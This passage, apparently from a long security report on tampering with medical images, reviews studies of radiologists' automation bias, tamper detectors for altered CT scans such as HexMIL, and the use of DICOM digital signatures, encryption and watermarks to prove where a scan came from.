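Guessing would score 50%. The multimodal models are general-purpose systems that accept images as well as text, not diagnostic software. On the ChatGPT set, GPT-4o scored 85%, GPT-5 83%, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 59% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. RSNA gives the range as 57 to 85%, which differs trivially from the abstract. It also describes 62 to 78% as the range of the radiologists' accuracy on the RoentGen images. This matters slightly more, because those are the limits of the confidence interval for the mean, and individual radiologists probably varied more widely.

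News accounts have also misreported the result from before the warning. MedBound Times' *AI-Generated X-Rays Fool Radiologists and Chatbots* reported that unwarned radiologists identified fake images only 41% of the time. According to the abstract, which Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists* reprints, 41% is the share of radiologists who noticed that the set contained AI-generated images (seven of 17). The other ten did not notice after looking at 77 of them. With so few radiologists, the true share could be anywhere from about 18% to 67%.

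All of these X-rays were entirely synthetic, and the signs that they were fake were spread across the whole image. Tordjman and colleagues list left-right symmetry, uniform grain and overly smooth bone. A fabricated nodule in a real CT scan leaves the patient's bones and vessels and the scanner noise unchanged elsewhere, so most of those signs are absent. The 75% figure therefore cannot be used to estimate how often radiologists would recognise a tampered scan.

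Another test of synthetic X-rays had a more hopeful result. In *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025), radiologists recognised 74% of synthetic images and 86% of real ones, and voting together raised their accuracy to 96.7%. Voting would not have helped in the 2019 blind trial, because nearly all the radiologists made the same mistakes.

### How much a wrong mark sways a radiologist

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) measured radiologists' over-reliance on a commercial product when reading genuine scans. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 MRI scans of the brain's blood vessels. In ten of the scans, the software had marked at least one harmless feature, such as a loop in a vessel. Every radiologist read every scan twice, once with the software and once without,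 at least four weeks apart. Each session included readings with and without the software, so practice could not favour either condition.

The radiologists rated each vessel from 1 (aneurysm certainly absent) to 4 (certainly present). At the places where the software was wrong, their ratings changed as follows:

| Readers (three in each group) | Rated "certainly absent" without software | Rated "certainly absent" with software |
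|---|---|---|
| Radiology residents | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Board-certified radiologists | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The residents also recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of these false findings, up from nine. But the software also raised their sensitivity for real aneurysms from 69% to 100%. Only the residents' changes were statistically significant within a group, and three readers per group are too few to show that specialists are unaffected. Two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it.

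The researchers probably made the effect larger by first showing the readers five correct marks to build trust, and by telling them to look at the marks before the scan itself. But the neuroradiologists' resistance may not carry over to well-made fabricated nodules, because a specialist can't recognise and dismiss these as they can a loop in a vessel.

Experience helped much less in another experiment, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Because a suggested category gives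 readers a complete answer and a mark only shows them a location, a product that displays a malignancy score may sway readers more than one that only draws a circle. The reader study should display exactly what the product displays.

The nearest parallel to a removed nodule is a cancer that the software fails to mark. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten British breast-screening readers on 60 mammogram cases, first alone and six weeks later with a commercial product. In the 14 cases where the software had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the software. Unlike a removed nodule, these cancers were still visible in the images.

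False marks had the opposite effect to the one Kim and colleagues found. In the 14 cases that the software wrongly marked, the readers' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. The displayed scores may explain this, since a low score beside a mark may reassure readers more than the mark alarms them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one healthy case in which the software's marks scored only 10 and 35 out of 100, and the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six to two. But every reader did the unaided round first, so practice or a changed idea of what to report could account for some of the difference in either direction.

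### Evidence from outside the altered scan

A doctor who wants to know whether a reported nodule exists needs information that the forger did not touch.

| Evidence | After an injection | After a removal | What may happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier scan held elsewhere | Shows no nodule | Shows the missing nodule | Very little, if someone looks before acting |
| A repeat scan | Shows no nodule | Shows the nodule again | Radiation and anxiety, or months of waiting |
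| PET-CT, which maps the uptake of a radioactive sugar | Shows no uptake, and no nodule on its own CT images | May show uptake where the altered scan looks normal | More radiation, and a few days or weeks of delay |
| Biopsy or surgery | Finds normal lung | Could find cancer, if anyone had a reason to do it | Bleeding, a collapsed lung, or loss of healthy tissue |

Nearly all of these checks help victims of injection more than victims of removal. A large injected nodule leads to a work-up, and each step may show that nothing is there. When a real nodule is removed from a scan, the result looks normal, so nobody orders a repeat scan, a PET-CT or a biopsy. Only an earlier scan or the next screening round can then reveal the nodule. A year's delay can harm the patient, since at the growth rate of the carcinoma that Revel and colleagues show, a nodule 7.4 mm across would reach about 18 mm in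 that time.

Comparing the scan with an earlier one is the cheapest check and the only one that costs the patient nothing. The earlier scan should come from another hospital or from the patient's own copy, since someone who can alter one scan in an archive may be able to alter the others. An old written report can also help if it lists each nodule's size and position. Zhou and colleagues point out that a patient's history and earlier images would quickly expose a completely replaced scan. A local edit is harder to catch this way because everything matches except one spot.

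When a nodule is absent from an earlier scan, the likely explanation depends on the time between the scans. Suppose that a new scan shows a nodule of 14.4 mm, the average size of the 2019 forgeries, and an earlier one shows nothing at that site. If the earlier scan could have missed a nodule of up to 3 mm, the volume has grown at least 111-fold, or 6.8 doublings. Over a year, that is one doubling every 54 days, which is possible for an aggressive cancer. Over three months, it is one every 13 days, which points to an infection, an error or a forgery.

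Genuine new nodules often disappear, so a repeat scan is easy to misread. If a forger injects a 7 mm nodule and the patient comes back three months later, the clean repeat scan looks like healed inflammation and the forgery goes undiscovered. A removal can also go undiscovered, because a nodule that was on last year's scan and is missing from this year's seems to have healed. A repeat scan within days is much more informative, since a solid 14 mm nodule does not heal in that time. This scan should be done on a different scanner and reach the radiologist by a different route, in case the forger can also alter new scans.

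In a PET-CT, the PET scan is limited evidence of whether a nodule exists, because small nodules and slow-growing cancers often show little uptake. A doctor may therefore take low uptake as a sign that the nodule is benign rather than absent. The CT images made in the same session are more useful because they amount to a repeat scan.

A needle biopsy through the chest wall also has a safeguard, because the doctor usually images the patient again to aim the needle and should find no nodule. Other routes are riskier. If the doctor guides an instrument through the airways using a map made from the altered scan, it may reach the right coordinates and collect normal lung. Doctors often assume that the instrument narrowly missed the nodule and try again. With surgery, doctors may learn there was no nodule only when the pathologist finds no tumour in the removed tissue.

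A reader study can measure how likely radiologists are to make these checks by recording what each one would do next. Some of the test patients should have an authentic earlier scan that radiologists see only if they request it. If the software's marks lead radiologists to refer more patients straight to biopsy and request fewer earlier scans, the marks make forgeries more dangerous, even if radiologists accept the same share of them.

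## Checking whether a scan has been altered

A nodule detector does not check whether a scan is genuine, so a hospital needs a separate way to do so. It can run a tamper detector, a model that looks for traces of editing in the image. It can also use proof of origin, in which the scanner digitally signs each file and the viewing station checks that the file has not changed since.

### Traces that editing leaves

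Investigators of doctored photographs often start by looking for a pattern left by the camera. Some pixels on a camera's sensor are slightly more sensitive than others, so the same faint pattern appears in every picture the camera takes. A patch that someone has pasted in or generated lacks this pattern.

Camera-noise methods work poorly on CT because no voxel corresponds to a single sensor element. The computer calculates each voxel from measurements that different detector elements make at hundreds of angles. If one element reads slightly high, the error tends to form a faint ring around the scanner's axis. In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues tried a camera-noise method on their altered scans and found that it did not work without adaptation. Grabovski, Yasur and colleagues also attribute the limited use of camera methods to the way medical images are formed, in *Back-in-Time Diffusion* (2024).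 Other photographic methods look for traces of compression, but Zingarini and colleagues point out that hospitals do not normally compress CT scans.

Editing also leaves other traces, such as slight blur from rescaling. Genuine CT noise has a texture because reconstruction makes the errors in neighbouring voxels depend on each other, and a network that fills a hole has to reproduce that texture. *CTForensics* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared the frequency spectra of authentic and generated slices, which show how much of an image is coarse pattern and how much is fine detail. In authentic slices, the strength fell smoothly from coarse to fine. Generated slices had streaks and uneven amounts of fine detail, and these faults varied between generators. A detector trained on one generator's faults may therefore miss another's.

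### HexMIL

*HexMIL* (Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) presents a tamper detector designed for unfamiliar generators. The detector examines a scan in small pieces. An edited cube 32 mm on each side takes up less than a thousandth of a typical chest scan, so a network that processes the whole scan at once can easily miss it.

The program cuts each slice into overlapping squares of 64 by 64 pixels. One network turns each square into a list of 512 numbers, h, and another gives the square a weight, α. The weights in a slice add up to 1, and the slice's own list is the weighted average:

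slice = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_N h_N

The program then repeats this process for each block of 32 consecutive slices, taking a weighted average of the slices' lists and calculating the probability that the block contains an edit. A longer scan has several blocks, and its score is the highest block probability.

Taking the highest score makes false alarms more likely in long scans. A scan of 300 slices has ten blocks. If each authentic block had a 1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the whole scan would have a 9.6% chance of at least one. A tester should therefore count false alarms per scan.

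HexMIL's first stage trains on labelled slices, so it needs more than the one label per scan, authentic or altered, that Pontorno and colleagues describe as sufficient. The team used the recorded position of each nodule to pick out the altered slices. A hospital that wanted to retrain HexMIL on its own forgeries would have to record those positions too.

The team trained HexMIL on forgeries from one of four sources at a time and tested it on the other three. The sources were the three generators in M3Dsynth and the altered scans from the 2019 experiment. The team measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that an altered scan scores higher than an authentic one. For example, if three altered scans score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three authentic ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the altered scan scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 89%.

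| HexMIL's AUC (%) | Tested on Pix2Pix | Tested on CycleGAN | Tested on diffusion | Tested on 2019 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Pix2Pix | | 91.6 | 99.3 | 88.4 |
| Trained on CycleGAN | 97.1 | | 98.3 | 94.2 |
| Trained on diffusion | 98.7 | 90.1 | | 90.5 |
| Trained on 2019 scans | 85.1 | 86.4 | 84.2 | |

The average is 92.0, compared with 82.9 for the best rival, ManTraNet, a network originally built to find manipulated areas in photographs.

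The generator's design doesn't explain these results very well. M3Dsynth's Pix2Pix forgeries use CT-GAN's design, so when HexMIL is trained on them and tested on the 2019 scans, the generator is nearly the same in both. Yet HexMIL scored 88.4 on that test and 99.3 on forgeries from the diffusion model, a completely different kind of network. The six tests within M3Dsynth average about 96, and the six involving the 2019 scans average about 88. HexMIL may be relying partly on the cutting and blending steps that all of M3Dsynth's generators share. The scores of 84 to 86 after training on the 2019 scans may also reflect a shortage of examples, since that collection has only 70 altered scans.

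HexMIL's use of slice position also gives cause for doubt. Giving the model each slice's position in the stack raised its average AUC from 86.7 to 92.0. The team suggests that the model learned which heights in the chest are prone to particular manipulations. That would help only if a real forger picked the same places as the people who built the test collection.

A radiologist who gets an alarm also needs to know where to look. HexMIL multiplies each square's weight by its slice's weight to make a map of the areas that most influenced the result. Pontorno and colleagues scored these maps in two ways:

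- Intersection over union (IoU) is the volume shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the volume that the two cover together. HexMIL averaged 42.4% on unseen sources. A box 21 mm a side around an edited cube of 16 mm would score about the same, so this is close enough to be useful.
- The pointing game counts how often the map's single strongest point falls inside the edited region. HexMIL managed 70.6%, so in about three scans out of ten the strongest point was somewhere else.

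A model with a good detection score may not produce a useful map. When the team replaced HexMIL's weighting method with self-attention, which mixes information from all the squares, the AUC rose slightly to 93.5 but the pointing score fell sharply to 6%.

Every scan in these tests came from LIDC-IDRI. Pontorno and colleagues acknowledge that they still have to test HexMIL on data from several centres and different scanning protocols.

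### A disputed lead over older detectors

HexMIL's nine-point lead may be largely due to how the team trained the networks it was compared with. Zingarini and colleagues had already tested several of the same networks on M3Dsynth, using a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of authentic scans. After training on Pix2Pix forgeries, TruFor, another photo-forensics network, caught 99.9% of the diffusion model's forgeries. Lowering the threshold can't reduce the share caught, so TruFor's AUC must have been at least 0.999 × 0.99, or 98.9%. Pontorno and colleagues report an AUC of 84.9% for TruFor on the same pair of generators.

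Both figures may be accurate for the version of TruFor that each team trained. But going by the older results, TruFor's average AUC across all six pairings of different generators within M3Dsynth is at least 95.3%, about the same as HexMIL's. A hospital choosing between the two would have to run its own comparison.

The older test also shows that ManTraNet's accuracy depends heavily on the threshold. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it classified only 53 to 57% of scans correctly, hardly better than guessing. With a threshold set on authentic scans, it caught 87 to 100% of the forgeries. ManTraNet ranked the scans well, which is what AUC measures, but 0.5 was the wrong threshold for separating them.

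### Learning from authentic scans alone

Grabovski and colleagues' method needs no labelled forgeries, so it cannot overfit to one generator. They train a diffusion model only on authentic scans, which teaches it to remove noise from real tissue. To check a suspicious spot, the program cuts out a patch around it, runs one denoising step as if the patch were a noisy image, and measures how much the patch changes. Generated tissue generally changes more than real tissue.

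On average, the method reached an AUC of 0.90 for injected tumours on CT and MRI, compared with 0.79 for the next best method that needs no labelled forgeries. For removed tumours, the reported averages were 0.96 and 0.91.

The 0.96 average for removals apparently excludes those made by CT-GAN, which matter most here. Grabovski and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like all the others they tried, struggles to detect when CT-GAN has removed a nodule from a CT scan. The first version of their paper gives an AUC of 0.55 for this, close to guessing, and even perfect scores on the other two sets of removals would bring the average to only 0.85. Pontorno and colleagues plausibly suggest that these removals are hard to detect because the filled area is statistically close to healthy tissue.

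Removal is even harder to detect because the program must be given a patch to check. A hospital could check for injection by running the program on each nodule the detector marks, but a removed nodule leaves no mark, so the program would have to search the lungs. Lungs of five litres contain about 150 cubes with 32 mm sides. If 1% of authentic cubes raised an alarm, again independently, more than three-quarters of authentic scans would have at least one alarm.

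HexMIL can search a whole scan, but its published averages combine results for injections and removals. Nearly three-quarters of M3Dsynth's forgeries are injections, so the average could be good even if HexMIL detects removals poorly. A buyer should ask for the two results separately.

### Wholly generated slices and local edits

Much of the research on fake medical images deals with images that are entirely computer-generated. A detector that does well on these may do badly on a local edit, which leaves nearly all of the scan untouched.

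Li and colleagues tested detectors on single CT slices from ten generators. Eight produced entire slices, while the other two, CT-GAN and a version of the public image generator Stable Diffusion, altered only a tumour. The detectors trained on authentic slices and on the output of one of the eight whole-slice generators.

| Detector | Average accuracy, all ten generators | CT-GAN edits | Stable Diffusion edits |
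|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' own | 96.0% | 89.8% | 91.1% |
| FreqNet | 86.5% | 98.5% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 62.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

FreqNet, which looks for unusual frequency patterns, ranked second on average but did clearly better than the top-ranked detector on both sets of local edits. Fabricated nodules are local edits, so a hospital worried about them would choose the wrong detector if it went by the average.

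Even FreqNet's results may overstate how well it detects edits. The authentic slices all came from CT-RATE, a public collection of chest scans, but the edited ones came from Grabovski and colleagues' test set, and CT-GAN's forgeries are edits of LIDC-IDRI scans. A detector could score well just by recognising which collection a slice came from. A fair test would include the original versions of the edited slices.

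Li, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection*, used only wholly generated images, from six types of medical imaging. Seven earlier detectors, retrained on this collection, classified 51 to 75% of the CT images correctly, while the team's own detector classified 92.7% correctly. Users can help the team's detector handle new generators by adding a few labelled examples, without retraining the network. On eye images from a generator absent from its training data, this raised accuracy slightly, from 86.6% to 88.7%.

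In *MedForge*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) studied local edits on a much larger scale. They took 30,000 authentic images and used ten text-guided image editors, including OpenAI's GPT-Image and Google's Nano-Banana, to make 30,000 images with an added lesion and 30,000 with a lesion removed. The dataset contains chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and photographs of the retina, but no CT scans. Their detector first predicts where the edit is, then generates a written explanation of its verdict.

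| Share classified correctly | Authentic | Lesion added | Lesion removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all ten editors | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Four editors left out of training | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| Added lesions left out of training | 95.2% | 93.4% | 99.2% |

Leaving four editors out of training increased the error rate on authentic images from under 1% to about 7%, even though the images were the same. In a hospital, weak training therefore causes false alarms as well as missed forgeries.

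These results probably don't carry over to CT. Chen and colleagues located each edit by comparing the image with its original and keeping only the areas that changed most, which suggests that the editors also slightly altered the rest of the image. If so, the detector could find traces throughout the image, whereas a program like CT-GAN changes only a small cube of the scan.

The explanations did not make the verdicts more accurate. A version of the detector that gave only a verdict scored 99.4%, slightly higher than the full version. A radiologist may still prefer a verdict with a location to check, but should not treat a fluent explanation as extra evidence.

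### When almost every scan is genuine

Nobody knows how often people alter scans, but it is surely rare. Suppose it happens to one scan in 10,000. A tamper detector flags 90% of altered scans (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of authentic ones (its specificity). The share of alarms that are correct is:

correct share = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

where p is the share of scans that someone has altered. In a million scans, the detector flags 90 of the 100 altered ones and 99,990 of the 999,900 authentic ones. Only about one alarm in 1,100 is correct.

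Better sensitivity would hardly help. If the detector caught every altered scan, one alarm in 1,001 would be correct. Specificity makes far more difference:

| Specificity (sensitivity 90%) | False alarms per 10,000 scans | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 1 in 1,112 |
| 99% | 100 | 1 in 112 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 1 in 12 |
| 99.99% | 1 | About 1 in 2 |

The required specificity depends on what happens after an alarm. If staff only have to compare the scan with an earlier one, 99.9% would be enough, because ten false alarms a year is tolerable in a programme of 10,000 scans. If an alarm postpones an operation, the hospital should want at least an even chance that the alarm is right, which requires a specificity slightly above 99.99%.

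No published test comes close to showing specificity this high. By the same reasoning as for failure rates, a tester would need 2,995 authentic scans with no false alarms to claim a specificity above 99.9% with 95% confidence, and 29,956 to claim 99.99%. Even with no false alarms on all 1,018 scans in LIDC-IDRI, the tester could claim only about 99.7%, and at that specificity one alarm in 34 would be correct.

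A hospital can also increase the share of alarms that are correct by running the detector only on scans that are more likely to have been altered, such as those submitted from outside to support an insurance claim. If one in 100 of those scans were altered, nearly half the alarms from a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would be correct.

### Checks for a tamper detector

The tester should set the threshold before testing and keep it the same for every set of scans, because adjusting it for each new set would hide the weakness the test is meant to find.

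| Check | Scans to use | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen generator | Forgeries from a generator and an editing program that the developer did not use | Share caught, with injections and removals separate |
| Unfamiliar scanner | Authentic scans from every scanner model and reconstruction setting in the hospital | False alarms per scan for each one |
| Routine processing | Authentic scans that the hospital has compressed, anonymised or turned into thicker slices | New false alarms after each step |
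| Unusual position | Forgeries at heights and depths where the training data had few | Share caught, compared with common positions |
| Location | Whole scans, with no hint of where the edit is | How often the map points to the edit |

Forgeries from a new generator aren't a hard enough test for a detector if the other editing steps are the same as in the training data, as they are for M3Dsynth's three generators. Results also depend on which generator made the training forgeries. In Zingarini and colleagues' test, an image-recognition network called Xception detected 86.1% of CycleGAN's forgeries after training on Pix2Pix's, but only 37.8% after training on the diffusion model's, with the false-alarm rate set at 1% both times.

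Scanners that use neural networks to reconstruct or clean up images deserve particular attention because their authentic scans contain texture created by the network. LIDC-IDRI predates this technology, so a detector trained on that collection has had no examples of this texture and could flag authentic scans as altered. These false alarms could affect every scan from one machine, and a false-alarm rate averaged over the whole hospital would partly hide the problem.

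Test results for tamper detectors also go out of date. A forger could use a published detector as the discriminator when training a new generator, which would then learn to avoid producing the features the detector relies on. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse their released model to make forgeries harder to detect.

### A digital signature from scanner to screen

A digital signature shows whether a scan file has changed since it was signed, however small or realistic the change. Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine (DICOM), the standard format for medical scans, already has fields for storing signatures.

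A signing scanner has a pair of mathematically linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and shares the public one in a certificate, a file in which an authority that the hospital trusts vouches that the key belongs to that scanner. A scan then goes through these steps:

1. The scanner reconstructs the images and writes them to DICOM files, usually one per slice.
2. For each file, it runs the pixel values and other chosen fields, such as the patient's identity, through a hash function. This turns any amount of data into a short code, the digest, often 256 bits long. Changing one voxel by 1 HU changes about half of those bits.
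3. It combines the digest with its private key to produce the signature, and stores this in the file with the certificate and a list of the fields it covers.
4. The files travel to the hospital's picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which stores them, and later to the radiologist's viewing station.
5. The viewing station calculates the digest again from the file it has received. Using the public key, it checks that the signature matches this digest, and it checks that the certificate is valid and comes from a trusted authority.

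If both checks succeed, the signed fields have not changed since the holder of the private key signed them. Anyone who injects a nodule into an archived scan changes its pixels and cannot produce a matching signature without the private key. If each file has its own signature, the failed checks also show roughly where the scan was edited. In a scan with 300 slices of 1 mm each, an edit that spans 32 mm across the slices breaks about 32 consecutive signatures.

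### What a valid signature can miss

A forgery made before step 3 passes every later check. For example, malicious software on the scanner's computer could add a nodule after the scan is reconstructed but before it is signed. Signing as early as possible shortens this period but does not eliminate it. If a hospital signs its archived scans today, the signatures can prove only that the scans have not changed since today.

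A scan can also be altered after it has been checked. Mirsky and colleagues warn that malware in the viewing application could change the image as the radiologist opens it. The nodule-detection software often receives its own copy of the scan directly from the scanner or archive, so if only the viewing station verifies signatures, the software may analyse an unchecked file.

Someone can also change any field that the signature does not cover. If the patient's identity is not covered, they can attach a healthy person's genuine scan to a sick patient's record, and the signature will still be valid. Signing each slice separately doesn't reveal that a slice is missing unless the hospital also keeps a signed list of the complete set.

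A signature protects a scan only if someone checks it. A forger can also delete the signature, which leaves a file that looks like any unsigned scan. The viewing station therefore needs a list of the scanners that sign their images, and it must treat a missing signature from one of them as a failure.

In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues reported that they had never seen digital signatures in use, although some PACS suppliers offered them. It is unclear how much has changed since. In 2026, Pontorno and colleagues still described hospital image systems as typically outdated and lacking robust security, but this was a remark in their introduction, not a survey finding. A hospital can check whether its equipment supports signatures in the DICOM conformance statement, a technical document that manufacturers publish for each product. The hospital's PACS administrator should know whether the feature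 is switched on.

### Encryption and watermarks

Encryption in transit protects a scan while it moves between machines. The sending machine scrambles the data, and only the intended receiver can unscramble them, so someone who taps the network can neither read the scan nor alter it unnoticed. Certificates also let each machine verify the other's identity. But the protection ends when the scan reaches the archive, which decrypts it for storage. Anyone with access to the archive can then alter the scan, and the viewing station would receive the altered version over a secure connection.

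In 2019 even this protection was often missing. A PACS supplier with more than 2,000 installations confirmed to Mirsky and colleagues that its hospitals did not turn encryption on, because it was "not common practice".

A digital watermark is part of the image itself, so it remains if someone deletes a signature from the file. In a simple version, the scanner replaces the last binary digit of each voxel's value with a digit from a secret pattern. This changes the value by at most 1 HU, far less than the noise in a low-dose scan. If someone later generates new tissue, about half the voxels there no longer match the pattern, and the mismatches show where the image was edited.

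Harmless processing can destroy a fragile watermark as easily as tampering does, because resampling or lossy compression changes the last digits of pixel values throughout the image. Mirsky and colleagues found no medical device that used watermarks and thought this might be because the added noise could interfere with diagnosis. A hospital that used them would have to check that its nodule software gives the same results with and without the watermark.

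### Checks for proof of origin

Each signature check has a definite correct result, so testing a signature system takes far fewer scans than testing a tamper detector. The tester makes copies of a signed scan in a test installation and sends each one along the normal route.

| What the tester does | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Changes nothing | The scan passes without a warning |
| Changes one voxel by 1 HU | The check fails |
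| Deletes the signature | The viewing station warns that a signature is missing |
| Alters the image and signs it with an unknown key | The check fails, even though the signature matches the image |
| Uses a certificate that the hospital has withdrawn | The check fails |
| Removes a slice, or swaps in a signed slice from another patient | The viewing station warns that the set is incomplete or mixed |
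| Corrects the patient's name by the hospital's usual procedure | The scan passes, with a record of who changed and re-signed it |
| Alters the image before the scanner signs it | The scan passes, which confirms the known gap |

The tester should repeat the failing cases on the nodule-detection software, which should either reject the scan or pass the warning on with its results. Likewise, to check encryption, the tester should offer each machine an unencrypted connection and one with an untrusted certificate. The machine should reject both.

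The tester also has to examine how people respond when a scan fails the check. Someone has to receive the warning, hold back any treatment that depends on the scan, and fetch a clean copy from the scanner, which may keep images for only a few days. Someone also has to keep the altered file as evidence.

Most failed checks will have innocent causes, such as an expired certificate or software that rewrites files when it moves them. If these affect one scan in 100, a programme with 10,000 scans a year will have 100 false warnings, as many as from a tamper detector with 99% specificity, and staff will soon learn to ignore them. Unlike a tamper detector's errors, most of these have a cause that the hospital can find and fix. The tester should run the check silently on several weeks of ordinary scans and trace every failure before any radiologist sees a warning.
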